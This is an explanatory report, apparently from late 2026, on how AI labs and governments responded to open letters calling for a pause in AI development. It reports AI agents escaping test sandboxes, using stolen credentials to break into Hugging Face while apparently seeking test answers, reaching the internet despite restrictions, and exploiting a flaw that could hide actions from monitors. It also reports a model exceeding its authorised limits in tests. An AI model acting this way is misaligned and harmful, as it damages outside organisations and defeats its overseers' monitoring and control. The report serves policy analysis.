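The letter may have had effects that outsiders couldn't see. A lab could have tested a model for longer because of it and never said so. Peter Reiner, a signatory the MIT students interviewed, seems to have believed this. But Gemini is strong evidence that the signatories did not get the pause they asked for.

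### Promises to stop

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Under these policies, a company would pause if the company itself judged a test result to be dangerous, whereas the signatories of the letter wanted a pause to start immediately.

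The research group that later became METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had been developing the idea of such policies, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Both explain the policies more directly than public concern after the letter does, though that concern may also have encouraged them.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause AI development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the usual argument that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The promise would also have protected nobody if Anthropic expected to break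 it.

Critics thought the change removed the policy's main purpose. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The new condition is also hard to meet. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage from Dario Amodei's November essay in which he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore seldom have much of a lead.

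In June 2026, four months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The two decisions are consistent, because a company that is unwilling to pause alone has a reason to want a mechanism that would make its competitors pause too.

Protesters had already asked for such a promise. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Google DeepMind told reporters that safety was a priority but did not make the promise.

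### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that perform tasks on a computer by themselves) could carry out cyberattacks. The agents broke out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

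OpenAI first restricted its research on 20 July, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter limits. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic procedure rewards its successes. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

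The staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared eight days after the first restrictions, so its publication can't have prompted them. The incident may have contributed to both. OpenAI stopped work to repair its security, and employees at several companies, many of them alarmed by the incident, signed a letter about what might come next.

The letter could still have affected how long the restrictions lasted, but OpenAI gave other reasons. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites the incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The post does not mention the letter. Its title uses the letter's word "pacing", but this is uncertain evidence of influence because OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and might have supplied that word.

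Endorsing the letter committed OpenAI and Anthropic to little. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Amodei signed the letter, but Altman did not. Altman still said that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026). He wanted any slowdown to avoid looking like regulatory capture or collusion between the labs.

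### How much stopped

The evidence about Astra tested one of the promises from 2023, OpenAI's pledge to pause development of any model that reached the "critical" level of risk until it could build better controls. On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this. By then OpenAI had moved some of the work on Astra to more secure systems and concluded that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. The pledge seems to have had some effect, since many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new requirements. But OpenAI judged both the danger and the safeguards itself, in less than four weeks.

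OpenAI also published figures showing that, in the week after 7 August, the share of its chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount working on other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that researchers had probably moved some of their work to models that the new rules did not cover.

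This matters for any proposal to pause a particular kind of model, because a lab that stops work on its most capable model still has its chips and researchers and can use them to improve its methods for the next one. But the figures describe only the August restrictions. After 20 July, computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply, and OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system also adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

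The delays were short. OpenAI later said it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and that this model performed better on its benchmarks than any earlier one.

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, after its own models escaped from test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

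### OpenAI's second pause

In September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

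OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began around 20 September, several days before the public heard of it. The Los Angeles Times instead reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI's own dates suggest that it paused because of the escape, though readers of the Los Angeles Times report could easily have concluded that it was responding to public embarrassment.

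OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws through which they could escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

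OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report. This is difficult to judge from outside the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI's controlling non-profit must answer for decisions that include resuming work so quickly after the Hugging Face incident, with only some of the problems fixed.

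At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Who agreed with Amodei

Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared, and Musk also endorsed it. They had less to lose by agreeing than by refusing, since Amodei wanted limits that would apply to every frontier company. Altman's one specific commitment was to give outside evaluators the same access that Amodei had promised at Anthropic.

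Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay supports his view that a company can act alone when it finds a problem, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that competition may lead companies to stop too late or too briefly.

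Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also rejected a slowdown. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of an article on the dispute, notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips.

Yann LeCun is the most persistent opponent. He declined to sign the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023 and the scientists' letter in October 2026. In 2023, while working for Meta, he said a call to delay research looked to him like a new wave of obscurantism, meaning deliberate opposition to the spread of knowledge. He thought governments should regulate products and leave research alone.

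LeCun's reasons in 2026 were partly technical. In a lecture in Paris four days after Amodei's essay, he argued that large language models, which OpenAI and Anthropic build, are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence or to endanger humanity (described in Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026). If he is right, a pause on training them would do little to prevent a catastrophe. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of model, so he too has a commercial interest in this view, though he held it before he founded the company.

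Yann LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the escapes of AI agents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test software (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). OpenAI's tests support part of this explanation, since its agents found flaws in the sandboxes.

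But a leak that let an agent out doesn't explain why the agent tried to get out. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident in a simulation and left tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, went after those targets in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never went after them. LeCun could reply that better training evidently fixed the problem, so it was an engineering problem after all. His opponents could answer that OpenAI had to shelve Astra's successor because it strayed outside its limits.

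LeCun also attacks Amodei's motives. In November he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since 2019 to stay in control by getting governments to outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reported this alongside a July statement by Amodei that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on such models. Amodei has, however, warned since 2023 that nobody can withdraw an open model after releasing it, which is a reason to restrict dangerous open models whether or not he stands to profit.

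### A delay without an accident

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and "was not due to any safety or security incidents". Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its makers intend, and to make the model harder to steal.

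Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It had also dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these projects would make up for some of the lost time.

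Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors.

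A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system may be. The limit would rise in steps, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before moving to the next step. They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that labs calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limit or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

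| Company and period | What came first | What the company stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face incident, then evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for most, until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models entered outside systems | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks |
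| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits in tests | Planned October release | No date announced |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

In four of the five cases, the company had just found a problem in its own systems or models. In 2023 there was a famous call but no comparable incident, and the labs carried on. Incidents therefore explain when companies stopped better than open letters do. The calls may still have made it easier for executives to admit to a pause. Now that more than a thousand people in the industry have asked for a way to slow down, a company that pauses looks responsible, whereas a few years earlier it might have looked as if it was falling behind.

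Anthropic's delay in November is the pause most likely to have resulted from a call for one, but the call came from its own chief executive, Amodei. He may have been acting on the beliefs he had published. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he wrote the September essay after researchers had left Anthropic and warned of existential threats, so they may also have influenced him. If they did, their resignations may have had more effect than the signatures on public calls for a halt.

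The delay may also have suited Anthropic financially. Each new generation of models is much more expensive to train, and Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that investors can see a path to profit more easily if labs stop spending billions on an endless race. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. Its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but a broker also recommended the shares that day, so the delay may not have been the reason.

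No outsider could have stopped any of these companies from resuming. Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if he is not satisfied with its progress by January, but he and his colleagues will make that decision.

### The outside evaluators

Altman's promise of outside evaluators, made in reply to Amodei's essay, is the clearest case of a company acting because of a call. By the end of November both men's companies had agreements with evaluators, but on very different terms.

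Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it.

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those its own risk-assessment teams have, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic's models are built. Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information from their reports, but it can't stop them from publishing. They can also tell readers whether they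 thought a removal was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will study a limited subject. Apollo, for example, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed.

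In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the work but concluded it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot access the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain people, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the company would treat the agreements as a first step.

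OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. All three now say that the agreements make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders, which would be a serious obstacle for an evaluator who depends on conversations with staff.

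Even evaluators with full access could miss dangerous behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to predict from tests how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said test results become less reliable as systems become more complex, especially when several agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

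## How governments have responded

In 2023, the pause letter's signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI labs did not pause voluntarily. No government did, and none has ordered a halt to frontier AI development since. Governments responded in weaker ways, such as quoting the letters in speeches and founding institutes, but it takes care to work out which of these responses the letters helped bring about.

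### Six levels of response

Responses differ in how much they commit a government and how much they bind developers. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. acknowledgement, when an official says the government has heard the warning;
2. quotation, when an official repeats the call's words as a reason for policy;
3. a hearing, when legislators or diplomats question signatories or debate the demand;
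4. a new body, such as an institute, a taskforce or a permanent dialogue;
5. a rule that obliges developers to do something, such as report their safety tests;
6. a halt, which forbids developers to train certain models.

The first three responses require almost nothing from a government. A new body requires money and staff, but developers can usually ignore it. Only a rule or a halt limits what developers may do. A stronger response isn't necessarily better, since opponents of a halt would consider one a serious mistake.

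### Four tests for influence

A historian checking whether a petition changed a decision can start with the timing. The decision must come after the petition, with enough time between them for officials to have prepared it. Documents may also cite the petition or borrow its wording. Officials sometimes explain the decision later, though they may prefer reasons that make them look good. If they had planned the decision before the petition appeared, the petition could have changed the details at most.

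On 30 March 2023, a day after the pause letter made headlines, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order was a response to a leak of users' data on 20 March and the lack of age checks, not to the letter. ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check, and it never had to stop training any models.

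These tests are better at identifying letters wrongly credited with influence than at detecting influence that nobody acknowledged. For example, a minister might read a letter, become alarmed and never mention it.

### Britain in 2023

The British government published its AI policy on 29 March 2023, as newspapers were reporting the pause letter. It planned no new regulator and asked existing ones to apply five general principles. The government had outlined the same approach in July 2022, so the policy can't have been a reply to the letter.

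By early November, Britain had hosted the first global summit on AI safety and set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. The extinction statement probably contributed to this change of emphasis. Within a day or so of its release, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the government was looking at the risk very carefully. In October he quoted the statement in the speech announcing the institute, attributing it to hundreds of leading AI experts.

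However, the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in mid-March, about two weeks before the pause letter. The taskforce was originally meant mainly to build up Britain's own AI capability, so the calls didn't prompt its creation, though they may have contributed to its later turn to safety. Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the extinction statement appeared, and that meeting may have influenced him more than their signatures did.

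Sunak did not adopt the pause letter's demand. In the same October speech he said Britain would not rush to regulate. The 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration, including China and the United States, recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not agree to restrict training.

### Brussels, Washington and the UN in 2023

The European Union was already writing its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. On 17 April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament working on the Act published a reply to the pause letter. They found some of its statements unnecessarily alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and promised rules for such models. The final Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The member states had agreed in December 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose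 AI, so the letter did not create these provisions, though it may have strengthened them.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech in September 2023. In the same speech she offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train AI models.

In May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman alongside Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, rejected a pause, arguing that the rest of the world would not stop. In July he heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed both of that year's letters. Their signatures may have helped get them invited, but both were eminent enough to be obvious witnesses anyway.

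President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, probably more than anyone had yet used, and to share the results of their safety tests. Its text does not mention either letter. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. The remark was partly a joke, but it shows that things other than open letters can influence a president. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

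António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, gave one of the clearest acknowledgements of the calls in June 2023, when he said that the alarm about AI was loudest from the people who had designed it and that the world must take their warnings seriously. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI the following month. According to the Associated Press, it returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, when Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it on the risks. Both meetings were hearings, and neither led to a restriction on developers.

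### A moratorium in the House of Lords

The effect of the October 2025 superintelligence statement is easier to trace in Britain. On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated whether the government should propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened by thanking ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A few weeks later he opened an article, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, with the 2025 statement, which he called a "clarion call". The debate took place six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident can't have prompted it.

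The peers cited experts constantly but drew different conclusions from them. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, thought a moratorium was "our only hope". He said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The actual share was 48%, just short of a majority. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, contrasted Geoffrey Hinton's view that superintelligence may be close with Yann LeCun's that it is far off. He concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable and suggested legally requiring companies to open their models to safety tests. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, considered a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president.

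The government didn't commit itself. Three days before the debate, a minister had told peers that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it, and that regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February another minister acknowledged that "some experts" expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 and pointed to the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute (Parallel Parliament). In July the government was preparing a bill to make regulation more favourable to growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

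### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* gives the full definition). This avoids the difficulty of measuring AI against human intelligence, but a regulator would have to judge what a system could do to the state before anyone had built it. The bill therefore also gives the government powers over "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers could use to build such a system.

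Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that more than 125 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Fewer have publicly asked for a ban on superintelligence. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two Houses, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that 15 former ministers signed the letter. The letter's lower total fits the pattern that more precise demands attract fewer signatures, though ControlAI also had longer to collect names for the broader call.

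The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Without government support, the bill had little chance of passing, because bills from individual MPs rarely get enough parliamentary time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would make little progress beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

The government also rejected a more modest proposal, which some peers wanted to add to a cybersecurity bill, to let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. The Cabinet Office said Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the same systems elsewhere. That is a good objection to relying on a national shutdown power to stop AI worldwide, but a weaker one to having that power for emergencies such as an AI system attacking British hospitals from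 a British data centre.

Another Labour MP, Darren Jones, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene. He argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings from AI companies are genuine. A politician who takes that view doesn't need to decide how far to trust the experts, because companies that falsely claim to be building something lethal may need supervision too.

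### The American bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in late September 2026 that comes closer to the demands of PauseAI and the 2025 statement than anything a government has proposed.

The temporary part of the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold also used in PauseAI's proposal and the EU's AI Act. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause. Unless the bill makes an exception, this would stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous behaviour.

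The permanent part would ban superintelligence. Unlike the prohibition in the 2025 statement, this ban has no conditions for ending it, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

The ban might also take effect much sooner than its name suggests. According to the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would cover systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say today's frontier models already do. The sponsors' press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes systems that exceed human abilities in most domains. The bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". A Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, lists unauthorised cyberattacks among these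 characteristics. OpenAI's models carried out such an attack in July.

Under the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, companies that broke the law could lose the right to operate, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who supported the bill. But Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, which has campaigned for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, did not endorse the ban and preferred "a more measured approach".

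Both sponsors appealed to experts. Casar said, accurately, that experts were warning of countless deaths. Sanders said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." This overstates their agreement, since AI researchers' estimates of the danger vary widely and most of those surveyed did not want slower progress.

The open letters' influence on the bill is harder to establish. The bill's central demand resembles the 2025 statement's, and Sanders had held a briefing with experts the week before. But the sponsors' press release emphasised recent discoveries about what AI models could do, such as hacking into computers. A bipartisan group of ten House members who wanted faster action on other AI bills also cited the escapes of AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Even ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, credited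 an Anthropic engineer's resignation with making lawmakers take notice. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, cites the 2025 statement as a sign of political momentum but doesn't claim that it caused the bills.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, then called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from the first day. The bills were still in committee and will lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

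### Moratoria on data centres

Some American communities have restricted the construction of data centres, which frontier developers need. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, about 45 data-centre measures were on local ballots in November, and voters approved about 33 restrictive ones. The voters mostly objected to higher electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

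In September 2026, the independent Australian MP Andrew Gee introduced a bill for shutdown mechanisms for advanced systems and a moratorium on new AI data centres. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* notes that existing data centres could keep running and that Parliament had not scheduled further debate. Such measures could slow AI companies, but support for them is poor evidence of support for a halt to training, because a voter might approve of superintelligence and still not want a data centre nearby.

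### The White House's answer

When AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, the Trump administration had already begun to intervene in the release of frontier models. In June, Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. But his policy ruled out mandatory licensing, according to The Standard.

In September, Trump repeatedly rejected a slowdown. He told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win overall, according to Roll Call. A few days later, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Vice President J.D. Vance instead told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". That returns the decision to the companies, whose employees had asked the government for help.

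On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it. The outside auditor resembles the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier. Amodei also wanted companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, but these measures concern how each company supervises itself.

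The accord may still have some effect, because a company that has publicly promised to admit an auditor will find it embarrassing to refuse one. It could also make a binding law less likely by letting the administration argue that companies are already dealing with the problem.

### Washington and Beijing

The dialogue between the United States and China is the closest any government has come to what the July letter's signatories requested. After Trump's summit with Xi in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

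The letter appeared two months before the announcement and could have influenced it, but there is no direct evidence that it did. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reported that American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI alongside trade talks several days before the summit. The July incidents also gave both governments a practical reason to want a warning channel.

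In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. He expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

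Shared tests and a warning channel could help with a future pause, because countries pausing together need to know what each other's models can do. But neither government has promised to slow down. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). At the Shenzhen meetings, Trump repeated that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he added, "we have to watch it".

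### The scientists' letter and the EU

The European Union had effectively rejected part of the scientists' letter four days before it appeared in October 2026. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) mentions her view alongside the letter, which might give the impression that she was answering it.

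The Act covers some of what the scientists wanted. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents to the EU. But it doesn't explicitly require them to isolate models capable of cyberattacks from outside networks, and the EU can't supervise a model that a company tests in California and never offers in Europe. The scientists wanted an international body partly to close such gaps.

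### What the calls asked for and what governments did

| Call | What governments were asked to do | Closest response | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Impose a moratorium if labs did not pause | Extra duties in the EU's AI Act | Rule |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Sunak and von der Leyen quoted it, and Britain set up an institute | Quotation, new body |
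| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence | Lords debate, and bills without government support | Hearing |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support international work on tools for pacing | US–China dialogue and warning channel | New body |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Help companies coordinate and negotiate with rival states | White House accord and US–China dialogue | Voluntary promises, new body |
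| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Create an international body to enforce standards | None beyond existing rules such as the AI Act | None |

Governments have adopted the warnings more readily than the demands. A president or prime minister can quote the extinction statement without restricting any company, which may be why it appears in official speeches more often than the pause letter. The responses in the table are only the closest matches to the demands, and several would probably have happened without the call.

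Supporters of the calls often argue that they matter even when governments refuse, because they widen the *Overton window*, the range of policies that politicians can propose without seeming extreme. Some evidence supports this. In May 2023 the senator who chaired the first major hearing on AI dismissed a pause, and in September 2026 another senator introduced a bill to impose one. The Lords debate is better evidence, because it took place before the summer's incidents and its sponsor cited the 2025 statement and thanked the campaigners.

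The evidence is weaker for the bills of September 2026, which followed the incidents and a prominent resignation. Sanders was already one of the most left-wing senators, so his bill doesn't show that a halt has become acceptable to moderates. Support from Republican leaders or a governing party would be more convincing, but neither the White House nor the British government has offered it.

A wider debate hasn't always led to stricter policy. In late 2023, American developers were legally required to tell the government about their largest training runs. Since then, senators have proposed banning superintelligence, but Trump has revoked the reporting requirement and replaced it with voluntary arrangements.

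## Earlier scientific moratoria and what became of them

No government has halted frontier AI development, but scientists called for halts to other dangerous work long before AI, and some of those halts happened. Comparing these cases gives some idea of what helps a halt start and last.

### Nuclear tests

In May 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling wrote an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, arguing that fallout from every test damaged people's health around the world. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, presented the United Nations with more than 9,000 signatures from over 40 countries.

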